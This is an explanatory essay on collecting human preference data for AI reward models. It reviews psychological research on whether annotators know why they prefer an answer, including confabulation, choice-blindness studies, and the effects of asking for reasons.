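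*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that response times can also be used to recover the average strength of preference in a group, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. This would solve the earlier problem of the 20% who strongly prefer B. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. It worked on simulated data and on real choices between smaller payments soon and larger payments later, but the researchers couldn't test it on chatbot data because standard datasets don't record response times in a usable way.

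Response times are harder to interpret for text, where an annotator may take a long time simply because the answers are long. Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons, comparing times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length. The times were still a poor guide to how strongly annotators preferred an answer, perhaps because they included time spent giving reasons and other ratings.

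Using annotators' statements of whether their preference was slight or clear improved the reward model's score on a newer version of RewardBench by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The level of agreement among the four annotators of each pair was the best signal, and raised the score by 3 points. It is expensive, since the developer has to pay for four judgements of every pair. All four annotators would also agree about both the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice, so their level of agreement can't be used to tell the two apart.

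## Do people know why they preferred something?

A written reason could supply some of the information a choice leaves out, such as whether an annotator objected to a spelling mistake or to dangerous medical advice. This only helps if people's reasons describe what led to their choices. Psychologists have argued since 1977 about whether they do, and the best evidence on each side comes from very different tasks.

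### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

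Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with scent. They suggest that shoppers are used to looking around before they buy, so people may have held off choosing the pairs they saw first.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, word pairs like this doubled how often students gave the answer the researchers had in mind (here, the brand Tide), from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers, though nearly all could still remember the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Both reasons could be true, but neither explains why memorising "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to say Tide.

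Nisbett and Wilson concluded from results like these that people usually explain a choice by judging what would be a plausible cause, not by recalling how they made it. They base that judgment on theories that they mostly share with the people around them. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may be right. But she could have reached that answer by thinking about why people in general enjoy parties, and then checking that nobody she strongly disliked was there.

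Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to be accurate when the real cause comes to mind easily, seems plausible, and has few plausible alternatives. For example, someone knows why she dislikes a stranger who has just hit her. They expected explanations to be wrong when the real cause seems too trivial to matter, such as an item's position or the order in which people see things, or when the cause is that something didn't happen.

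An experiment by Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long application from someone who wanted to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent grades, and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant in four ways and then said how each fact had influenced each judgement. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed how such facts would influence them. Nisbett and Wilson give the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

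| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three judgements, the readers' reports had little to do with what had influenced them, yet closely resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting an explanation as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

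### Objections to the experiments

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own predictions of those influences were no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The question about the stockings implied that one pair was better, so anyone who took it seriously had to find a difference.

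Many of the denials may have been correct. Suppose 40 out of 100 people choose the rightmost of four identical pairs. About 25 would have chosen it if position had no effect, so position may have changed the choice for only 15. The other 25 would be right to deny that it affected them. The researchers can't tell which people belong to which group.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978. According to a summary on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, they objected that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate and that no evidence could refute the theory as stated. They also reanalysed the job application experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes.

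The original analysis could easily have missed such evidence. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts about the applicant, and with five points even a correlation of 0.8 can arise by chance. Averages also hide differences between people. If half the readers liked the applicant more for spilling her coffee and the other half liked her less, the average effect would be close to zero, even if all the readers knew exactly how they had reacted. Because each reader saw only one version of the application, nobody could observe how a fact had affected any particular reader.

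The charge that no evidence could refute the theory is less convincing, since Nisbett and Wilson say that a report more accurate than an outsider's guess would count against it. But equal accuracy between readers and outsiders wouldn't prove the theory. A reader might remember being impressed by the applicant's grades, while an outsider might give the same answer by working out that good grades would impress anyone.

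### What people can remember about a decision

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report whatever they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. Reports are most reliable when people think aloud during a task, and next best when they answer a specific question immediately afterwards. After a longer delay, people have to retrieve the information from long-term memory, which is harder and less complete. If they never paid attention to something, they have nothing to retrieve and can only infer an answer.

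In some experiments, the rules or reasons people gave almost always matched what they did. In one, people stated a rule for sorting cards and then placed a card, and they put it somewhere other than where they had said in only 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people gave reasons consistent with where they had put the card in all but two of 1,962 trials.

Ericsson and Simon argued that most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had questioned participants in ways likely to fail. Some participants were asked too late, and others were asked questions that they couldn't have answered from memory. For example, participants were asked why they had accepted more electric shock than average, but people don't compare themselves with the average while deciding how much shock to take.

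Delay can't explain the stockings result, though, because the researchers asked people for their reasons as soon as they announced a choice. Nisbett and Wilson say that in almost all of the research they describe, the questions came immediately, often within seconds. Ericsson and Simon's theory can still explain the result if shoppers paid no attention to position while judging quality, because they would then have no memory of its influence to report.

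Although they reach different conclusions, the two sides agree on much of what people can report. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel, what they are planning, and often the intermediate steps of their reasoning. Ericsson and Simon point out that their own theory says people can report these same things. An annotator who thinks aloud can therefore probably say with some accuracy that the third paragraph confused her. It is harder for her to say whether the confusion decided her choice, because she would need to know what she would have chosen if the paragraph had been clear.

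The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and introspection with both reasoning and looking back on a decision. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the stockings and that the last pair struck her as the finest. She would be ignorant only of why it struck her that way, which introspection was never supposed to reveal.

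This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an AI developer much. A developer who reads that an answer "felt clearer" wants to know which features of the text made it feel clearer, so that the model can produce them again. Those features are causes of the process, and according to the article, introspection does not target such causes.

### Explaining a choice after a swap

Someone's explanation of a preference is usually hard to disprove, because nobody else can see what caused the preference. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden got around this by asking people to explain choices they had not made.

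Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then asked for their reasons, and in some of these used a card trick to replace the chosen photograph with the rejected one. People were then explaining their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. Across all versions of the experiment, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. The researchers called this failure choice blindness.

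When people don't notice a swap, the explanations they give are confabulations, meaning that they are sincere but don't describe what caused the choice. One participant explained a swapped choice by saying "I like big eyes". That may well be true of her in general, but it can't explain her choice, because she had picked a different face.

The researchers expected people to explain swapped choices differently from real ones. A person describing a face she rejected should presumably be less enthusiastic, less specific and less certain. Independent raters scored the explanations for these qualities without knowing which were which, and their scores showed no difference. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a closer comparison with a new group of 80 people. Leaving out the swaps that people had noticed and some unusable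 recordings, there were 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. The researchers counted different kinds of words and used a statistical method that measures how similar texts are in meaning. They found very few differences between the two sets.

If people explained their real choices from memory of the decision, we might expect those explanations to differ from invented ones. The similarity between the two suggests that some explanations of real choices are confabulated too, as Nisbett and Wilson believed. But in both cases people had a face in front of them and had to say what was good about it, so they may have just described what they saw. There are only so many things to say about a face, so someone could remember her real reason and still give an answer that resembles an invented one.

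People in the 2006 study had four seconds to look at each pair, and judging a stranger's face is an unusual task. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, therefore tried the method on 180 supermarket shoppers. The shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, rated each from 1 to 10, and said which they preferred. They then sampled their choice again and explained why they preferred it. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different jam or tea in each half. Before the second sample, an experimenter secretly turned both jars upside down, so the shoppers were given the jam or tea they had not chosen.

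Only about 14% of shoppers objected at once. Another 6 or 7% said at the end that they had noticed something, and about 12% said that the taste or smell had changed, without realising that they had the wrong product. If all of these count as detections, shoppers detected about a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers detected fewer than half of the swaps.

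The shoppers could clearly tell the products apart. They rated this as easy (7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea), and those who missed a swap were as confident in their choices as those who had no swap. Politeness is also unlikely to explain the missed swaps, because the researchers revealed the trick before asking a final time whether people had noticed it, which gave them good reason to say yes. Half the shoppers knew they would take home the product they chose, but this did not make them more likely to detect a swap, and with tea it made them less likely to.

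Shoppers noticed more swaps when the products were very different. With jam, they also noticed more when they had rated the two products further apart. Choice blindness therefore seems to be strongest when the preference is weak, and it does not mean that people have no preferences.

### Testing AI annotators

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same method on the kind of task that AI annotators do. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of their choices, they saw one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. In four trials per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

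The participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 trials, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four swaps. The 95% confidence interval for the undetected share is 86% to 94%, assuming the trials are independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because all 18 detections came from 11 people.

In one trial, a participant read two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The other claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. When the rejected answer appeared on the next page, the participant praised it as specific and accurate for making that claim.

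This example is more dramatic than most. Wu had language models compare each justification with both answers, and then checked their classifications by hand:

| What the person's justification described | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| Something in the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Something in the answer that replaced it | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

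When a swap went undetected and the justification could fit only one of the answers, it fitted the one the person had really chosen 62% of the time. For example, someone wrote that an answer gave more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, although the answer on the screen did not. These people seem to have remembered what they liked about their choice. They may have missed the swap because they started writing without rereading the page, which would be reasonable if they trusted the website.

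Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Including the 11 who did object, 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong.

A fluent rationale is weak evidence that the writer knows why she chose an answer. In about a fifth of the justifications, people praised features of an answer they had rejected. Wu found that people spent about as long justifying undetected swaps as justifying their real choices, and wrote about as much. A developer therefore can't rely on a rationale's length or tone to spot a confabulation. About a third of the rationales were too vague to be useful, even if they were sincere.

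The results don't show that the first choices were arbitrary. Participants saw both answers when they made each choice, before the swap. Someone can choose for a good reason, fail to notice that the screen has changed, and then describe whatever is on it. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, also found the opposite mistake, in which people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action. This suggests that people sometimes check what they did instead of looking closely at what they got. A person could make both mistakes by keeping poor track of their choices, even if their preferences were good.

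The 91% also doesn't mean that any of the annotators' choices are wrong. The website had already recorded each choice correctly, and real annotation websites don't swap the answers. Wu argues that undetected swaps would corrupt the training data, but that would only happen if the choice people accepted afterwards replaced their original one. Annotators usually don't have to justify their choices, and when they do, they can often still see both answers, as Wu acknowledges.

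In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models on the result. For a small model, reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers; for a larger model, this took 33%. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, the small model's accuracy in ranking pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who watched only accuracy would probably not notice the damage. The experiment does not measure how many labels were wrong to begin with.

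Wu also calmly told 15 AI judges that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this while they could see their earlier explanations. When Wu had them give their initial choice without an explanation, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to accepting 51.7%. In this experiment, a written explanation was useful as a record of the choice, whether or not it described what had caused the choice.

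### People who knew what mattered to them

The experiments above looked for mistakes by hiding a cause or swapping an outcome. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) instead measured how accurately people can describe ordinary choices between options with several known features, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their five studies included 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out what had mattered to somebody else.

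Each of the 723 participants made 100 choices between two options. In two of the studies the options were imaginary homes to rent. In the third they were real films, and participants later had to watch the trailer for one of them. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as the size of a home or the amount of traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing, which encouraged them to read the table. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

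Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a 100-point scale from not at all to completely. Morris and colleagues compared these ratings with the weights that people's choices implied. In the standard model, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes:

value = (weight 1 × attribute 1) + (weight 2 × attribute 2) + … + (weight 9 × attribute 9)

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.3 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.66. Home B scores 0.4 and 0.9, so its value is 0.48, and she should usually choose A. The researchers know only the attributes and the choices, so they have to infer the weights. If she keeps choosing homes like B, a weight of 0.75 for size must be too high. A computer program tries different weights until it finds the set that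 best accounts for all 100 choices. This resembles fitting latent scores with the Bradley–Terry model, except that each score is now calculated from known attributes.

Many people don't weigh everything up like this. Some choose by a single attribute. Others count all the attributes they care about equally, or consider only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted models of these shortcuts and their combinations, and found that only 40% of people were using the full weighted sum. Earlier studies of this kind had assumed that everyone used it, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were. To check their method, they simulated decision-makers with known weights and confirmed that the program could recover those weights.

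For each person, they then calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. These are the averages:

| Measure | Homes (everyone saw the same pairs) | Homes (each person saw different pairs) | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports about themselves | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
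| Outside observers' reports about those people | about 0.63 | Not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second and third rows matter because some of the accurate reports were easy to give. About half the people in the home studies chose by a single attribute, and they only had to name it to get a perfect correlation. It is also easy to know that you ignored an attribute such as traffic. People were still fairly accurate when the researchers left these cases out. They were less accurate about their method of choosing, though they got it completely right two or three times as often as they would have by guessing.

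The observers provide the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for accurately working out that person's weights and method. They had a much better chance of being right than Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who had only a summary of the situation. The people who made the choices got no bonus, but for homes their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did, and for films five times as much. By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, this is evidence of self-knowledge.

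The accuracy of these reports doesn't prove that people were observing their own thoughts directly. A man who knows that he hates small homes could report a high weight for size without remembering any of the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think such background knowledge is unlikely to explain all of the accuracy, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and neither were observers who were similar in age and other respects to the person they were judging. The source of the accuracy may not matter much to a developer, as long as the reports are right.

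Experts had expected a lower correlation. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior academics gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. The experts were right about how many people would describe their method correctly (they predicted 36%), so they had specifically underestimated how well people knew what mattered to them.

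Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured, including reasoning ability and how insightful people considered themselves, explained most of this variation. An annotator's confidence in her own insight is therefore a poor guide to whether she knows why she preferred something.

### When reports are likely to be accurate

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The tables of homes met Nisbett and Wilson's conditions for accurate reports. Every attribute was visible, had a name and was a plausible reason to prefer a home, and the questions afterwards listed all nine. The stockings met none of these conditions, since the real cause was the pair's position, which nobody considered a reason. The results of Morris and colleagues do contradict Nisbett and Wilson on whether people know more about their choices than a well-informed outsider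 could.

Morris and colleagues did not test whether people notice influences like position. They put the two homes in random order, and their models contained only the nine attributes in the table. Someone who slightly favoured whichever home came first would have looked a little inconsistent, and nobody would have asked her about it. So the high correlations show that people know how much they cared about the attributes they knew they were considering, but not that they would notice anything else that affected their choices.

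The form of the question probably mattered as well. The correlations come from rating scales that named every attribute. People also described their choices in their own words, but Morris and colleagues did not analyse those descriptions in the paper. An annotator's rationale is usually closer to those free descriptions. It also concerns a single choice, whereas people in these studies described what had mattered over 100 choices. Someone could know that she generally cares most about size and still be wrong about why she preferred a particular home.

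Some features of a long AI answer are like the attributes in the table, and others are like the position of the stockings. If an annotator rejects an answer because it gets a date wrong or ignores the request for a list, she has probably noticed the problem and will report it accurately. But she may also favour an answer because it is longer, sounds more confident, or came second, without seeing these as reasons. If she then writes that it was "more thorough", she may be describing its content accurately or explaining a preference for length in more respectable terms.

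No table lists the relevant attributes, so the annotator also has to decide what they are. Morris and colleagues think people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when the attribute is less explicit. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to overlook the influence of things that didn't happen, but an annotator is more likely to notice and mention a missing safety warning if the other answer includes one.

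Guidelines make rationales harder to interpret. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers described, with some accuracy, how they weighed the evidence about a patient or a stock. They argue that these professionals may simply have remembered the rules from their training. An annotator whose guidelines put accuracy first might likewise write "more accurate" because she knows it is the expected reason. To check for this, Nisbett and Wilson suggest asking people, before they see any cases, how they would weigh the evidence, or asking how they think a typical colleague weighs it. If an annotator's later reports match her choices no better than those answers do, the developer could have learned as much from the guidelines.

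A developer who wants accurate reasons should probably ask about specific, named qualities soon after the choice, while both answers are still on the screen. (Asking may also change how people choose.) Even then, a rationale that doesn't mention length isn't good evidence that length had no effect. Changing such influences is a safer way to test them. If the developer reverses the order of two answers for half the annotators, and annotators overall choose whichever answer comes second more often, then position has affected their choices, whatever reasons they give.

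## Does asking for reasons change what people choose?

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. Trained tasters had judged the jams to range from good to bad, so the researchers could compare each group's ratings with the experts'.

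The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who had written about their major and 0.11 for those who had analysed the jams. For comparison, a taster who swapped the experts' best and third-best jams but otherwise matched the experts' ranking would have a correlation of 0.6, and one who instead swapped the best and fourth-best would have a correlation of 0.1.

In a second study, 243 students read about nine psychology courses they could take. Some wrote reasons for and against taking them, while others rated how each piece of information affected their decision. The "experts" this time were students who had already taken the courses. Wilson and Schooler report that both tasks moved students' choices away from expert opinion. According to *Thinking Too Much*, AcaWiki's summary of the paper, the effect was weaker for written reasons, and on one measure that group did not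 differ reliably from students who had only read the information.

Wilson and Schooler think that rating every detail makes options look more alike. This could be a problem for datasets such as HelpSteer2-Preference, whose annotators rated each answer on five qualities before saying which was better.

### Would people regret the choice?

Someone who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accepted this objection and instead studied whether people stayed happy with their choices.

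Researchers showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat with the caption "Gimme a Break". One group wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other wrote about their studies and career plans. The students then rated the posters and, as a surprise, got to take one home. About 25 days later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for.

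| Measure | Wrote reasons | Wrote about their studies |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the paintings (1 to 9) | 6.05 | 7.05 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 5.46 | 3.88 |
| Chose a painting | 64% | 95% |
| Later satisfaction (0 is roughly the average for everyone) | −0.26 | 0.26 |

When they picked their posters, the students who wrote reasons liked them at least as much as the other students liked theirs, so their satisfaction seems to have fallen afterwards. They probably didn't pick a poster just to look consistent with their reasons, because the experimenter had thrown the written reasons in the bin and the students chose in private from rolled-up copies.

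The study is small, and one result fits the theory poorly. If writing reasons causes regret by changing the choice, people who wrote reasons and still took a painting should have been as satisfied as those who took one without writing reasons. But their average satisfaction was −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the other group. Some who wrote reasons may have switched from one painting to the other, or writing reasons may have lowered their satisfaction in some other way.

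### Why reasons might change a preference

Wilson and colleagues argue that people who look for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words. Someone may enjoy a Monet but, when she tries to explain her reaction, find she can only say that the colours are a bit dull and a haystack is a boring subject. She then adopts the opinion her reasons support. Weeks later, she no longer thinks about those reasons when she looks at the picture on her wall, and her original taste returns.

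The written reasons support the first part of this account. Students who wrote reasons gave an average of 1.95 for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although students who did not write reasons mostly disliked those posters. The ratings from students who wrote reasons closely matched those reasons (a correlation of 0.93). It is harder to confirm that their original taste later returned, because the researchers never measured what these students thought of the posters before they wrote about them.

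The same thing could happen to an annotator. Suppose she is comparing two answers to a grieving user and prefers the one that has the right tone. The other has headings and covers two more topics, which are much easier to write about than tone. If she has to give reasons before she chooses, she may talk herself into choosing the answer with the headings.

Giving reasons seems to affect people's ratings less when they know the subject. Students who had taken few art courses rated the paintings 5.56 on average if they wrote reasons and 7.39 if they did not. For students who had taken more, the averages were 6.50 and 6.25. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject have more consistent opinions about it, so any reason they think of is likely to support the same judgment. They also expect giving reasons to cause little trouble when people judge something like a can opener, since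 there are only a few plausible reasons to like one and they are probably the real ones.

### How strong is the evidence?

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raise doubts about the jam study in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have relied on what they could remember. In an early version, five people wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though that is too few people to show much. Participants may also have adjusted their ratings to match their reasons because they thought someone would check.

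The psychologist Nalini Ambady found a similar result when she asked people to judge how effective college teachers were from short video clips, and compared their ratings with those of the teachers' own students. People who spent a minute listing reasons before each rating did much worse than people who waited a minute without listing any, so delay can't explain the result. People who answered immediately, or who counted backwards in nines while watching, did about as well as those who waited.

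Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching demonstration of the jam experiment shows a pattern like the original result, but a demonstration for students is weak evidence.

*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2023) used a meta-analysis and a large replication to test some psychologists' stronger claim that people make better complex decisions after distraction than after careful thought. Distraction gave no advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that people should avoid thinking about decisions, but the experiments did not test what happens when people have to write reasons.

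Newell and Shanks accept that giving reasons can change a preference. They point out that very few studies show the new choice to be objectively worse, rather than just different from the choice people make without giving reasons. The jam study measures agreement with experts, which is a poor standard for taste. Later satisfaction is a better standard, but the evidence about it here comes from 40 phone calls.

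### When giving reasons helps

McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, gave people one task that called for intuition and one that called for analysis. Thinking about reasons made their judgements worse on the intuitive task and better on the analytical one. Many judgements of AI answers call for at least some analysis. If two answers give different dates for a battle, an annotator who has to name the error will probably look up the date. In the study by Song and colleagues, translators agreed with each other more when they marked the errors in two translations side by side than when they just chose the better one.

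People may also work more carefully if they expect to have to justify themselves, an expectation psychologists call accountability. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reviews earlier research and reports that people who are accountable for how they reach a judgement use more of the available information, but also use irrelevant information more often. One earlier study found that accountability improved accuracy when people had to weigh several pieces of evidence, but not when they judged by remembering similar cases.

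Hoffmann and colleagues' own experiments found no benefit of either kind. In the first, 144 people learned to use the legs, antennae, wings and spots of cartoon bugs to estimate how poisonous they were. Over 250 practice rounds, one group had to justify 20 randomly chosen estimates right after making them. Each explanation had to be good enough for someone else to reproduce the estimate, and better explanations improved a person's chance of winning a €50 voucher.

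Justifying their estimates did not change how accurately people later judged new bugs, nor did it make them more consistent. The data were about five and a half times more likely if justification had no effect on accuracy in that test than if it had one. A second experiment with an easier scoring rule also found no effect. However, people became less confident in the estimates they had to justify. Asking for reasons after a judgement may therefore do little harm, at least when there is a right answer and people learn it from feedback. It is less clear whether this also holds for taste, because judging the bugs did not involve taste.

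### What happens when annotators explain their labels

*ER-Test* (2022) found no sign that annotators agree more when they have to explain their labels. Their agreement was 0.74 when they only labelled texts and 0.70 when they also explained each label, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their explanations also overlapped less when they had to supply a label too (0.66, compared with 0.78 for explanations alone). The researchers had already removed people who made little effort, and the comparison was part of an experiment on how long annotation takes, so the small difference in agreement may mean nothing.

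In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts, highlight the words that had influenced them, and explain how their own background had shaped the judgement. Workers deliberated more slowly, thought about other people's perspectives, and sometimes changed their view. The task, which included two rounds of judgements, took 32 minutes on average. The study was qualitative and had no comparison group, so it shows that reflection can change judgements but not whether the new judgements are better.

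Reading someone else's reasons also changes labels. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators decided whether social media posts were paid advertising, with or without explanations written by ChatGPT. The explanations made annotators agree more, but also raised the proportion of posts they labelled as advertising by 9.46%. Agreement could have risen because the explanations helped people spot real advertising or because they pushed everyone towards the same mistake. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales written by language models changed how plausible people rated answers to common-sense questions. A developer who shows annotators a model's reasoning to save them time may therefore collect labels that reflect the model's output rather than the annotators' own judgement.

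None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean asking a random half of annotators to explain their choices between AI answers, then checking whether that half chose more accurately than the rest or chose answers that users were happier with.

Reasons can still be useful after the choice, even if they don't improve it. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled how pairs of sentences were logically related and explained each label. They then read everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, and said which ones they accepted. The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotators who gave it rejected every explanation they had written for it. This separates mistakes from honest disagreement, which labels alone can't do, though some annotators may have changed their minds because a colleague argued well.

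*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) used explanations to make ratings from strict and lenient annotators more comparable. The researchers read 20 ratings and their explanations to work out how many points to deduct for each kind of fault. For example, annotators who chose "missing minor" often complained about a few absent names, while some who chose "missing major" said that half the information was absent.

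How much annotators write depends on what the developer asks for. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* limited explanations to one or two sentences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* had no such limit, and its explanations were more than twice as long and more often mentioned each of the qualities the researchers looked for. If a short explanation doesn't mention accuracy, the annotator may not have had room to include it.

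### "Why this rather than that?"

The students in the jam and poster studies explained their reaction to each item separately. An annotator comparing two answers can address the narrower question of why she prefers one to the other.

In 1990, the philosopher Peter Lipton illustrated contrastive explanation with the example of his three-year-old son, who threw his food on the floor and said he had done it because he was full. Being full explains why he threw the food rather than eating it, but not why he threw it rather than leaving it on his plate. Lipton thought a good answer to "why this rather than that?" has to point to a relevant difference between the two cases.

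Suppose two recipes both have clear steps, but only one gives the oven temperature. "It has clear steps" is a reasonable answer to "Why do you like this recipe?" but not to "Why do you prefer it to the other one?" The second question rules out everything the recipes share, so the annotator has fewer plausible but irrelevant reasons to choose from. Asking for a comparison may not solve the problem Wilson and colleagues identified, since one difference can still be much easier to describe than another.

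The American psychologist George Kelly's repertory grid, an interview method published in 1955, used contrasts to discover how a patient saw the people in her life. The interviewer picked three of them, perhaps her mother, a teacher and a friend, and asked in what important way two were alike and different from the third. If she said that two were easy to talk to and the third was guarded, the interviewer learned one of her criteria and its opposite, both in her own words. The interviewer found more criteria by repeating the question with other groups of three.

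The method works just as well for AI answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to tell her sister that she can't come to her wedding. Answer A is a long, warm message that she could send as it is. Answer B is a short list of advice on breaking the news kindly. Answer C is a blunt two-line message. An annotator might say that A and C are ready to send but B isn't. Asked for another difference, she might say that A and B consider the sister's feelings and C ignores them, and then that B and C are short and A is long. She then rates all three answers on each criterion:

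| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only advice (1) to ready to send (5) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Ignores the sister's feelings (1) to considers them (5) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Long (1) to short (5) | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose she likes A best, then B, then C. The last row alone would explain this order if she preferred long answers. No other row explains it alone, but the first two do together if feelings count for 60% and being ready to send counts for 40%, which gives A 4.4, B 3.4 and C 2.6. So she may care about kindness and convenience, or she may just like long answers. Seeing how she ranks a longer but unkind message would help to show which.

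The grid can therefore suggest criteria that a developer hadn't thought of, but the developer still has to test them against the annotator's choices on other answers. It finds only criteria that the annotator can put into words. A third answer can change how people see the other two, as the attraction effect shows, so it is safer to collect the annotator's choices between pairs separately.

### People change their criteria as they grade

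People often discover what they want from an answer by reading answers. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed developers using a tool that helps them write criteria for AI outputs and grade the outputs. The developers kept revising their criteria as they graded. The researchers called this criteria drift and compared it to teachers updating a marking scheme when they see which mistakes their students make. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade some outputs before they know their criteria. Switching models can restart the process, because the new model may make different kinds of mistakes.

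*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people expanded their criteria in response to what they read, but questioned whether their standards had changed. Suppose someone grading 20 answers adds the rule "no invented references" after seeing three of them. She would surely have objected to invented references beforehand if asked. But if she adds "must mention the weather" because the best answer happened to mention it, she has fitted her criteria to those 20 answers. Grading a new set would help show which kind of rule she has added.

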